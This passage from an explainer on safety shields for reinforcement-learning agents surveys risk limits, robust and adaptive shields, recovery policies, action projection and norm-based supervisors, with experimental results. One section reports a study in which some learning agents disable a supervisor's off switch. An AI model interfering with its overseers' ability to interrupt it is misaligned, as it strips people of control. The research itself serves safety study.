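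The *online* version needs no log. It blocks a new risky choice the first time, checks it after the episode, and permits it from the next episode on if there is room. The delay is necessary because a shield that updated itself during the evening would find room for the short route in whichever ward had just ordered. It would then let a courier take the short route everywhere on its first evening.

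### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on the slippery grid, a power-management task and two drone-delivery tasks, with three agents and three limits for each. The table gives their results for a "greedy" agent, which pursues reward and ignores safety, on the two drone tasks with a limit of 20%.

| Shield | Smaller task: chance of violation | Smaller task: choices allowed | Larger task: chance of violation | Larger task: choices allowed |
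|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Zero-risk | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| δ-shield | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Additive δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | 100% | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Offline | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Online | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

The original δ-shield matched the zero-risk shield because the agent could avoid all risk in these tasks. Despite its weaker assumptions, the pessimistic shield also permitted no more than the zero-risk shield. In the smaller task, the additive δ-shield and the optimistic shield hardly intervened.

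The new shields compared less well in the larger task, where the additive δ-shield stayed under the limit and allowed more choices than either constructed shield. But it did so without a guarantee, and a designer could not have known in advance that it would work in one task and fail in the other.

In most settings, constructed shields allowed the most choices of any shield with a guarantee, but they depend on useful data. For an agent that moved at random in the smaller drone task, the offline shield allowed 72.2% of choices, the same as the zero-risk shield, probably because a random agent seldom repeats a history that the shield has already checked. A version without memory needed less data, but with the greedy agent it allowed only 23.9% of choices in the smaller drone task and 16.0% in the larger one. The computing demands were modest. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions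 per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

### Who sets the limit, and for whom

The mathematics does not determine the limit, so someone has to choose it, and they should be prepared for the actual violation probability to reach it. The limit works like the cap in a constrained MDP, so an agent that maximises only reward can be expected to take as much risk as the limit allows. With the offline shield, the greedy agent in the smaller drone task had violation probabilities of 1%, 5% and 20% under limits of 1%, 5% and 20% respectively.

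A risk limit also means little unless it specifies a period. Jansen and colleagues suggest that a taxi's rule might limit the probability of a collision to 0.5%. If that limit applied to each trip separately, the chance of at least one collision in 200 trips could be about 63%. But *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a limit over an unlimited period can be almost as restrictive as a rule of zero risk, because an event with a tiny probability at every step will eventually happen. Designers often choose a fixed period, such as a mission or the life of a battery.

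Some methods vary the tolerated risk with the agent's success. Jansen and colleagues propose relaxing the δ-shield when the agent stops making progress and tightening it again once progress resumes. This gets a stuck agent moving, but it permits more risk because the task is difficult, and the people exposed to that risk may not have agreed to bear it for the sake of the agent's progress.

When the agent's policy is unknown, an optimistic shield may let patients be woken more often than the hospital intended, while a pessimistic one slows deliveries even if the courier was already within the limit. Few hospitals would wait for proof that an agent was unsafe before restricting it if the violation were a fatal overdose, but they might if it were a little noise at night.

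A saturated shield uses all the permitted risk without exceeding the limit, but it still has to allocate that risk. In the two-ward example, the hospital can let the courier wake patients in the north ward, in the south ward, or in each ward half the time, and all three options satisfy the same limit. Heck and colleagues' offline method chooses among them by the order of entries in a log, and patients in the north ward could reasonably object that this is not a good enough reason.

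## Can an agent explore safely when its environment is unknown?

A designer who sets a limit on risk still has to know how risky each action is. Suppose the hospital accepts up to a 15% chance that the lunch robot slides into cell 2 while it crosses the wet floor. The shield should then permit the move east from cell 5 only if the chance of a slide is within that limit. If nobody knows that chance, the hospital could estimate it by sending the robot east many times. But a shield that forbids the move until someone knows the risk stops the robot from collecting the data that could show the risk to be acceptable.

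The dilemma is milder for rules that tolerate no risk, because a zero-risk shield needs a complete list of what could happen but not the probabilities. It can guarantee safety from the first step, though the agent may never complete its task. To allow more actions, a designer needs some other knowledge in advance.

### The yardstick of an exact model

Pranger and Könighofer show how shields perform in MiniGridSafe, their collection of grid worlds, where the shield's model always matches the environment.

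In one test world, the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava, and slippery tiles push it north or south with probability 0.1. Some agents trained with a shield that blocked any action whose risk of eventually ending in lava exceeded a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, and others trained without a shield. Results were averaged over five runs. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had what the paper calls "only a small number" of violations. The unshielded agents also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into lava throughout training. In another test, with a patrolling opponent and a risk threshold of 0, the shielded agent kept avoiding capture, while captures of the unshielded agent rose steadily.

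An agent that accepts a 1% risk of touching lava in each episode would touch it in about ten of 1,000 episodes, even with an exact model. In an unknown environment, errors in the model add to this risk.

### Intervals instead of single estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their robust shield from samples. For each state and action that matters to the safety rule, they try the action repeatedly and count the outcomes. They then compute a *Clopper–Pearson interval* for the probability of each outcome, a range that contains the true value with at least a chosen confidence. If 10% of the lunch robot's trials end in a slide, the 95% intervals are as follows:

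| Trials | Slides | Single estimate | 95% interval | Robust shield with a 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 1.2% to 31.7% | forbids the move |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% | forbids the move |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 8.2% to 12.0% | permits the move |

A shield that relies on the single estimate would permit the move in all three rows. That is risky after only 20 trials. If the true chance of a slide were 20%, the robot would slide three times or fewer in about 41% of such experiments, which would put the estimate within the limit.

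The robust shield models the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an imaginary adversary chooses the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. The shield permits only behaviour that keeps the chance of a violation within the limit against every such adversary. Like the version for known probabilities, it uses a risk budget, but it calculates how much of the budget each action uses by assuming the worst case. After 1,000 trials, the move east uses 12 of the robot's 15 percentage points, even if the true risk is 10.

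The designer also has to divide the permitted error among all the intervals, because one wrong interval could make the shield unsafe. The ward has 6 cells and 4 actions, so there are 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 conceivable transitions, each with its own interval. For 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct, each may have an error probability of only 0.05 / 144, or about 0.035%. The upper end of the last interval in the table then rises from 12% to about 14%. A designer who already knows which transitions are possible needs fewer intervals and can make them narrower.

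Sampling alone can never prove that something is impossible. After a hundred trials without a slide, the chance of a slide might still be one in a thousand. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, 368 trials without a slide are enough to rule slides out at the confidence level used in the table.

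If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the shield's guarantee holds during and after training, so the guarantee has the same confidence level as the intervals. Under mild conditions, the best return available under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy as the number of samples grows.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this with 95% confidence in six small environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Every robust shield they could build met the required safety level. Shields based on single estimates often missed it with small and moderate samples, as in a Pac-Man maze with a 5% limit on being caught, although agents using them often earned high rewards. Agents with robust shields earned less at first, but approached the results of a shield with exact probabilities as the samples increased. In a slippery version of the maze, the intervals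 from the smallest samples were so wide that no shield could meet even a 50% limit.

All these samples came from a simulator, which can place the agent in any state and let it try any action without hurting anyone. One of the test environments was a 15×15 grid with five actions, where 20,000 samples for each combination of cell and action would mean 22.5 million trials. A hospital could not collect that much data around sleeping patients, even with a nurse ready to stop the robot. The 95% confidence covers only sampling error, so if the simulated floor is less slippery than the real one, the intervals will be narrow but wrong.

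### Learning the shield while the agent trains

Brorholt and colleagues do not use a simulator. Their agent collects data only by acting from its normal starting state, so violations during data collection count as real harm. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. The system estimates the probabilities, computes a shield, lets the agent train under it for 1,000 episodes, and then updates the estimate and the shield.

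If an action's risk is known only to lie between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and permits it. The robust shield treats an untried action the same way as one that is probably dangerous, so it can keep the agent out of large areas that are safe.

Brorholt and colleagues respond by letting the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps, when it takes a random action from the full set, including actions the shield forbids. An episode of 100 steps almost certainly includes at least one random action. When they restricted the random actions to permitted ones, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better ones.

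The trade-off is clearest in a task where the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The results are averages over 100 repetitions:

| Training method | Reward of final policy | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive shield, default estimates | 8.27 | about 4% |
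| Adaptive shield, intervals with a statistical guarantee | −2.56 | 0.0% |

The default estimates are also intervals, but they have no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Requiring such a guarantee eliminated the remaining violations here, but it also eliminated all the profit from the task.

A cautious shield did not always produce a safe policy. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random, the final policy under the default shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's 5% threshold. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often. This narrowed the intervals along that route and made it look safer than alternatives the agent had rarely tried, so the shield kept the agent on it.

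The shield also has to look far enough ahead, however good its estimates are. One task had a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, both 100 steps long. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road, where 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

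Brorholt and colleagues suggest that future work start with an optimistic shield and tighten it later. This would help the agent learn, but it would allow the most risk when the least is known about the environment, which is the reverse of how a hospital would normally introduce a new machine.

### A trusted way back to safety

Another approach lets the agent try unfamiliar actions as long as it can still return to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) assumes that the designer already has a simple *backup policy* and an *invariant set*, a region that the system never leaves while the backup policy is in control. For the car near the cliff, the backup policy could be to brake, and the invariant set could be every position where the car is parked short of the edge.

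The system uses a *Gaussian process* to learn how its actions change its state. This is a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of error, which is wide where there are few data. Before the agent's action takes effect, the shield predicts what would happen if the action went ahead and the backup policy then took over for N steps. The prediction for each step is an ellipsoid, a rounded region that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield lets the action through if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The agent can also practise risky behaviour inside the learned model, where mistakes cause no harm.

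The proof adds up the risk from each step. If each step has a tolerance of 0.0001, an episode of 1,000 steps has a total risk of at most 0.1, so the agent stays safe with probability at least 0.90. The bound itself holds with confidence 1 − δ, and only if the Gaussian process is *well calibrated*, meaning its margins of error are wide enough. The proof also assumes the predicted states are roughly normally distributed.

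Goodall compared the method with two algorithms that only cap the expected cost of violations. The table shows how safe the trained agents were, averaged over five runs. For each task, it lists whichever of the two algorithms earned more reward.

| Task | Return with backup shield | Measured safety | Proved minimum | Return with capped cost | Measured safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 171.0 | 0.811 |
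| Driving up a hill | 91.3 | 1.000 | 0.90 | 73.2 | 0.884 |
| Steering round an obstacle | 22.9 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 34.2 | 0.000 |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.90 | 1,005 | 0.976 |

With the shield, the agent lost most of its return in the first task and none in the second. It became perfectly safe only at the end of training. The system starts with random experience, and Goodall reports temporary violations early on, while the Gaussian process was still poorly calibrated. The theorem does not cover this early period, when an agent in an unknown environment most needs protection.

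The hopping robot results show how much the method depends on its backup policy. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The return of 1,000 came entirely from the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps, with none from moving forward. Goodall attributes this result to the difficulty of verifying a large enough invariant set for such a complex machine. The backup controller for this task came from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics. The method therefore requires someone to understand the system well enough in advance to know how to rescue it.

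### Enlarging a safe region with fresh data

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) start with a small safe region, rather than a rescue policy, and try to enlarge it. They look for a set of states from which the agent can stay inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume a *linear MDP*, where each transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and only the weights are unknown. This lets the system use what it learns in visited states to draw conclusions about unvisited states with similar features.

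For a state x and action u, the system computes a cautious estimate of the chance of staying safe:

ℓ(x, u) = θ̂ · φ(x, u) − β σ(x, u)

Here φ(x, u) is the list of features and θ̂ the estimated weights, so the first term is the best prediction. The second term is a margin for error, where σ(x, u) is large if the data contain few similar examples and β sets the level of caution. The shield permits u if ℓ(x, u) is at least 1 − ε. The algorithm starts with all states that satisfy the safety rule and repeatedly removes those with no sufficiently safe future until the set stops shrinking.

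The resulting set may look safer than it is, because the algorithm used the same data to choose the set and to judge it. It would be a similar mistake to toss a hundred coins ten times each, pick the one with the most heads, and estimate its bias from those same ten tosses. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect a second, independent dataset and use it only to check the finished set. The agent must not learn from this dataset, and the policy that collects it must not depend on the agent's current policy or shield. If the system reuses its data, which would be convenient, they regard the method as a practical template without a proof.

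At a 95% confidence level, an unsafe set passes the check at most 5% of the time. This is a weaker guarantee than 95% confidence that any set that passes is safe. If only one proposed set in ten passes, half of the sets that pass could be unsafe and the theorem would still hold.

The certificate's meaning also depends on N. Hashimoto and colleagues write out their training algorithm for N = 1, which limits only the risk of leaving the set at the next step. The risk can still add up over a longer run.

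The shield was tested on a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, with 30 runs for each of two learning algorithms. It raised the number of runs without violations from 9 to 30 with each algorithm. The car reached the goal in more runs with one algorithm (DQN), up from 23 to 28, but in fewer with the other (SARSA), down from 23 to 20, probably because the shield restricted the aggressive moves that build momentum. The level of caution in these runs was a tuning parameter separate from the confidence in the theorem, so the results show how safe the shielded runs were but don't test the certificate.

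### When the agent cannot see where it is

An agent may know how its environment works but not which state it is in. Suppose the floor is dry and the lunch robot's position sensor has failed, so the robot could be in cell 4 or cell 5. Moving north is safe from cell 4, but from cell 5 it would wake the patient, so the shield must forbid it until the robot has ruled out cell 5. The robot can do this by moving west. If it was in cell 5, it moves to cell 4, and if it was already in cell 4, the wall keeps it there. It can then go north safely.

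*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* applies this method more generally. The shield keeps a list of every state the agent might be in, updates it after each action and observation, and permits an action only if the agent can still satisfy the rule from every list that might result. Six cells give 63 possible lists, and each additional state roughly doubles that number. The test environments had at most a few thousand states, and the shields took a few minutes to compute.

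As with the water tank, the designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. For a rule that only forbids certain outcomes, the model can include transitions that never happen. If the rule also requires the agent to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible. Otherwise, the shield might let the agent into a dead end because the model wrongly includes a way out.

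The experiments covered six small grid tasks, and the agents trained for 5,000 episodes with at most one violation in each. The table gives the average number of violations per task.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

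Other agents received the list of states they might be in but had no shield. The list often helped them learn faster, but they still broke the rule because they had to learn by trial which actions lead to disaster from those states.

The shield made little difference to the reward in a task where the agent must reach an exit while evading a faster robot. An agent moving at random reached the exit about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it, so most of the shielded agent's early episodes were safe but taught it little about succeeding.

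### Certain, probable or measured

"Safe during learning" can therefore mean quite different things:

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | Safety during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk shield, even with partial observation | every possible transition | certain |
| Robust shield | a simulator or earlier data, plus the possible transitions or their minimum probability | probable |
| Backup policy with a Gaussian process | a rescue controller and its invariant set | probable after calibration, only measured before |
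| Certified safe set | features and an initial safe region | probable if fresh data certify each new set |
| Adaptive shield | every possible transition | only measured |

The certainty in the first row still depends on a complete list of transitions.

A probabilistic guarantee usually contains two probabilities. A robust shield might offer 95% confidence that the risk per delivery is at most 5%. The 95% applies to the data used to build the shield, so if those data were misleading, the risk could exceed 5% on every delivery until somebody replaced the shield. A hundred hospitals sharing that shield would then all exceed the limit. If each had instead built a shield from its own data, at most about five would be expected to exceed it.

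The adaptive shield belongs in the last row even when its intervals have a statistical guarantee, because the agent ignores the shield on 5% of its training steps. The evidence for its safety is the number of violations Brorholt and colleagues counted in their tests, and a clean record over a few runs does not rule out a substantial risk. For example, the 30 safe runs out of 30 on the hill are compatible at the 95% level with a failure rate of up to 9.5% per run.

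## What does an agent learn when its choices are replaced?

Most of the agents described so far chose from a short list of actions, so a mask or shield could check every action on it. A robot that sets its own speed can choose from infinitely many speeds, so its permitted action set is a range rather than a list. A safeguard has to turn whatever speed the robot proposes into one inside that range, and how it does this affects what the robot learns.

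### Three ways to correct a speed

Suppose a robot can drive at any speed from 0 to 4 metres per second, but may close at most half the remaining gap to a wall in each one-second step. If the gap is d metres, the permitted speeds run from 0 to d/2 metres per second. The robot is 2 metres from the wall, so it may drive at up to 1 metre per second, but it proposes 3.

A safeguard can replace the proposal with a fixed safe action, such as stopping, or with a random speed between 0 and 1. The term for choosing the closest permitted speed, which is 1, is *projection*. *Continuous masking* reshapes the policy so that its whole range of outputs fits the permitted range:

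executed speed = lowest permitted + (proposal − lowest possible) × (width of permitted range / width of full range)

A proposal of 3 is three quarters of the way from 0 to 4, so the robot drives at 0.75.

| Method | Proposal of 3 | Proposal of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed replacement | 0 | 0.8 |
| Random replacement | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Projection | 1 | 0.8 |
| Continuous masking | 0.75 | 0.2 |

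The methods also give the robot different experience. If an untrained robot proposes speeds spread evenly between 0 and 4, three quarters of them are above the limit of 1. On those steps, the robot stands still under fixed replacement and drives at exactly the limit under projection, which teaches it much less about slower speeds. Random replacement and masking spread its speeds evenly between 0 and 1.

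Krasowski and colleagues noticed another side effect of projection in their experiments. Moving to the edge of the permitted set often left the agent with a much smaller set at the next step. If the robot keeps proposing a speed of 3, the gap shrinks from 2 metres to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and its top permitted speed falls to 0.125.

### A comparison on a simulated quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. They used five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds each. No agent with a safeguard broke the safety rule. Without a safeguard, the three continuous-action algorithms still had violation rates of 94% to 96% on the quadrotor task after training.

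The table shows quadrotor results for two of the algorithms. PPO learns only from actions its current policy has produced, while TD3 can reuse older experience. Rewards closer to zero are better. The correction rate is the share of steps on which the safeguard changed the agent's proposed action. Masking has no comparable rate because it rescales every proposed action.

| Method | PPO: reward | PPO: corrections | TD3: reward | TD3: corrections |
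|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed replacement | −0.27 | 27% | −0.26 | 5% |
| Random replacement | −0.39 | 23% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Projection | −0.31 | 47% | −0.25 | 26% |
| Continuous masking | −0.43 | n/a | −0.16 | n/a |

Masking did worst with PPO and best with TD3, so the results do not support one ranking for all algorithms. Random replacement earned the most reward on average across the five algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable controller, partly because small rounding errors sometimes left their solver unable to find any safe action.

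Their version of masking requires the permitted set to be a box with the same centre as the full range of actions. This is restrictive when an agent controls several things at once. If a car may drive fast only when its wheels are nearly straight, the safe combinations of speed and steering do not form a box, and a box drawn inside them leaves out many of them. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends masking to convex sets, which are shapes without dents or holes. Two of its three versions performed best on four benchmarks, while the third was slower and performed less well.

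### When different proposals have the same result

Projection can also keep the agent from learning how far its proposals are from the permitted range. Suppose the best speed for the robot is 0.6. Proposals of 1.5, 3 and 4 all become 1 and earn the same reward, so the robot gets no sign that 1.5 is closer to the best speed than 4. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

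The effect is clearest for algorithms that output a single action and improve it using a *critic*, a second network that estimates the value of each action. The algorithm moves the proposed action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. An accurate critic gives every proposal from 1 to 4 the same value. The slope at 3 is therefore zero, so the robot keeps proposing 3 and driving at 1.

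A designer can instead build the projection into the policy as its last layer. The critic then rates only executed speeds, and its slope at 1 correctly shows that driving more slowly would be better. But to update the proposal, the algorithm multiplies that slope by how much the executed speed changes when the proposal changes. When the proposal is above 1, this amount is zero, so the update vanishes again. With several controls, only the part of the update perpendicular to the boundary disappears, and the agent can still learn to move along the boundary.

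Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same whether the projection is inside or outside the policy. For some algorithms that sample actions from a probability distribution and estimate only the values of states, even the training updates are identical. The two designs differ for algorithms that output a single action. Projection inside the policy makes the lost part of the update exactly zero, whereas with projection outside it, the amount lost depends on the critic, whose errors may leave a useful slope. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the projection was inside the policy.

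The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × (proposal − executed speed)²

With w = 1, the penalty is 4 for a proposal of 3, 1 for a proposal of 2, and 0 for a proposal of 1. This gives the agent a reason to move its proposals towards the permitted range. A fixed penalty would be the same at 2 as at 3, so it would not favour 2 over 3. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed those with constant penalties or none, including in tests on real quadrotors.

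When the projection is inside the policy, a penalty in the reward does not restore the lost update, so training needs a separate correction term. With a suitable term, this design matched or outperformed, across a range of environments, the design that keeps the projection outside the policy and adds a penalty to the reward.

### Punish the proposal or credit it?

When a method overrides an agent's proposed action, the designer must decide how to score the proposal. The robot proposed a speed of 3 but drove at 1, so the reward it received is for driving at 1. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options.

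The designer can punish the proposal with a negative reward. The robot then learns that a speed of 3 is a bad choice at this distance without hitting the wall. But the final policy may still propose unsafe speeds, because the robot may never have tried some speeds at some distances, and its network may generalise badly to them.

The other option is to credit the proposal with the reward for the safe action. Under projection, proposals of 1 and 3 then earn the same reward, so if 1 is the best permitted speed, a policy that always proposes 3 is optimal. That policy is harmless while the shield is on, but without it the robot would reach the wall in two thirds of a second. The shield therefore has to stay on after training under either option.

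Krasowski and colleagues tested these two options and two more. The third records the safe action as if the agent had proposed it, and the fourth stores that record along with the agent's original proposal and a penalty. The table shows the results on the quadrotor task for a version of PPO that chooses from a finite list of actions, with unsafe actions replaced by random safe ones.

| What the agent learns from | Corrections after training | Reward |
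|---|---|---|
| Proposal, credited with the safe action's reward | 2% | −0.13 |
| Proposal, with a penalty | 0% | −0.11 |
| Safe action, as if the agent had proposed it | 82% | −0.42 |
| Safe action and punished proposal | 32% | −0.38 |

Recording the replacement action instead of the agent's unsafe proposal means that nothing in the agent's experience discourages it from repeating that proposal. This substitution also violates PPO's assumption that its data come from its current policy. TD3 does not make this assumption, and with random replacement its correction rate stayed between 6% and 13% under all four options. The penalty did not reduce corrections for TD3.

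The 2% in the first row is low for an agent that was never punished. Random replacement probably discourages unsafe proposals even without a penalty, because a random safe action is often worse than one the agent would choose itself. With projection instead of random replacement in the same test, the shield corrected 46% of steps without a penalty and 2% with one.

Even the 0% in the table comes from only 30 test episodes, so it does not show that the shield is unnecessary.

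### Which algorithms take the correction into account?

The scoring rule is only part of the explanation, because learning algorithms also differ in how they estimate the future. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a *modified-action MDP*. It adds one component to an ordinary MDP:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π

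In an ordinary MDP, this is π(a | s). The definition covers masks and shields, as well as a supervisor who examines the agent's whole policy before deciding whether to intervene.

Many algorithms learn the value of an action by moving their estimate towards a target:

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next action

The "next action" can mean the best available action, the action the agent would choose, or the action that is carried out. In an ordinary MDP, all three lead to an optimal policy, but when something modifies the agent's actions, they can lead to different policies.

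| Algorithm | Next action in the target | Response to modifications |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the one with the highest estimate | ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | one drawn from the agent's own policy | ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | the one carried out | allows for later ones but ignores the current one |
| Evolution strategies | none, since they compare whole policies by total reward | allows for all of them |

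Suppose the hospital's courier must choose between two corridors. In the east corridor, running is worth 10 and walking is worth 2, but a supervisor makes the courier walk nine out of ten times it tries to run. In the west corridor, the courier can only walk, which is worth 6.

Q-learning values the east corridor at 10, the value of its best action, so the courier goes east. There it tries to run every time and earns an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. Empirical Sarsa learns from what happens and values the east corridor at 2.8, so the courier goes west and earns 6. If it were ever in the east corridor, it would still try to run, because it values running there at 10. An evolution strategy would also favour the west corridor.

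Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa both learn from their current policy, but only Empirical Sarsa responds to the supervisor. Learning from the current policy therefore does not explain the difference, although earlier researchers had suspected that it did.

These results assume that the algorithm records the action carried out. If Q-learning recorded the courier's proposal instead, it would treat the supervisor as part of the environment, value an attempt to run at 2.8 and send the courier west. Langlois and Everitt note that the supervisor can be treated this way only if its modification depends solely on the current state and the policy's choice in that state.

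The convergence proofs also require every action to be carried out infinitely often in every state. A supervisor who lets the courier run one time in ten can satisfy this condition, but a shield that always blocks running cannot. Under such a shield, the algorithm's estimate of what running is worth would never change from its starting value. The proofs cover only algorithms that store their values in a table, not neural networks.

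Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless the agent disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random.

| Algorithm | Left the off switch alone | Avoided the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | yes | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | yes | no |
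| Empirical Sarsa | no | yes |
| Evolution strategy | no | yes |

Designers would want an agent that doesn't interfere with its supervisor but does avoid damaging its own ability to act. No algorithm achieved both. An algorithm that ignores modifications to its actions has no incentive to interfere with its supervisor, but it also fails to avoid the damage. Langlois and Everitt suggest recording the executed action when a supervisor interrupts the agent, and the proposed action when the agent damages itself.

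In a third test, a supervisor blocked some of the behaviour that a faulty reward encouraged. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept proposing the blocked behaviour and earned little reward, while the evolution strategy earned the most. Langlois and Everitt consider the two low-scoring agents arguably preferable, because their repeated attempts make the fault in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

### A shielded agent that never learned the rule

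In these examples, a designer might be content for the agent to ignore the restriction as long as it stays in place. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) examined what happens to an agent's policy when a rule forbids something the reward encourages. They generated 24 random 12×12 grids, each with a goal worth 10 points, ten pits that each carried a penalty of 10 and ended the run, and ten coins worth 5 each. The agent was obliged to avoid all the coins with a probability above 0.75.

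The agent began with a random policy and arbitrary guesses about the reward in each cell, and it corrected those guesses as it explored. A shield blocked any action that would violate the obligation. After every run, the agent changed its policy in the direction that, by its current estimates, would raise its reward.

The shielded agent's average reward rose to near zero, and it never took an action that violated the obligation. But Shea-Blymyer and Abbas calculated that its policy became less likely to meet the obligation without the shield, with the average probability falling below 0.2. The updates considered only reward, so the agent never learned to avoid the cells that the shield kept it out of. The paper reports this result for certain initial guesses about the rewards, so it need not happen every time.

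Other agents, also behind a shield, were trained with an *alternating gradient*. Before each update, the algorithm calculates the probability that the current policy would meet the obligation without the shield. If that probability is too low, the update raises it. Otherwise, the update raises the expected reward. With this method, the probability of meeting the obligation without the shield rose during training instead of falling.

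Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a designer could then remove the shield to save computing power. Their results do not quite support this for the random grids, where the average probability levelled off below 0.7, short of the required 0.75. The method also needs the environment's transition probabilities to calculate its updates, and a designer may not have them.

The training algorithm therefore affects whether a restriction changes the choices an agent would make without the shield. Both kinds of agent obeyed the rule while the shield was on, so a designer would have had to look at the actions they proposed, not just those they executed, to tell which had learned to avoid the coins.

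## Can ethical and legal norms be written as sets of permitted actions?

The rule about coins in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's experiment did not depend on any other rule. Laws and moral codes contain many rules that modify one another, so whether an action complies with one rule can depend on several others.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives an example from traffic law. A car may not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right at one if that is safe. To apply these rules, an automated car also needs definitions. Turning right counts as proceeding, since otherwise the permission to turn wouldn't be an exception, and moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe. Logicians call rules of the form "X counts as Y" *constitutive norms*. If a cyclist is half a metre from the car's right side, the exception doesn't apply and the car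 has to wait. Once the cyclist has gone, the permitted set A(s) contains both waiting and turning right.

Exceptions can be specific. Makarova and Abbas imagine a home-care robot that must give a person their medication after breakfast, except on fasting days. Norms can also conflict, as the ward rule and the blood deadline did for the courier, and the designer must then decide which one takes priority.

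*Contrary-to-duty obligations*, which take effect only after the agent has violated another obligation, are the hardest norms to write as sets of permitted actions. In an example from Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a driver must keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind comes closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front. In the classic case from philosophy, James Forrester's "gentle murder" (1984), Smith must not murder Jones, but if Smith does, the murder must be gentle.

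Norms describe how an agent ought to behave, and people write some of them expecting that others will be broken. A shield for a physical rule doesn't need instructions for what to do after a violation, because it is meant to make violations impossible.

### A theorem prover at every step

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a *normative supervisor*, first presented in 2021, that recomputes the permitted action set at every step. The supervisor translates the agent's situation into a list of facts and passes these and the norms to a theorem prover. The prover uses *defeasible deontic logic*, a logic of obligations in which further information can overturn a conclusion. It accepts an obligation if some rule supports it and every rule against it either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger one. The supervisor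 then removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the remaining action it values most.

If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. For each action in turn, it assumes that the action is obligatory, reruns the prover and computes

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated.

The agent chooses among the actions with the highest score. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed resolving conflicts between scriptural commands by preferring the command that conflicts with the fewest others. The score counts rules without weighing their importance, so an action that breaks one grave rule can score higher than one that breaks two trivial rules.

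Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, in a 20×11 maze with two ghosts. When Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. A "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. Pac-Man can only move or stop, so constitutive norms have to define which moves count as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts if a scared ghost could reach the same cell. The agent had learned to play without any norms. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games.

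| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
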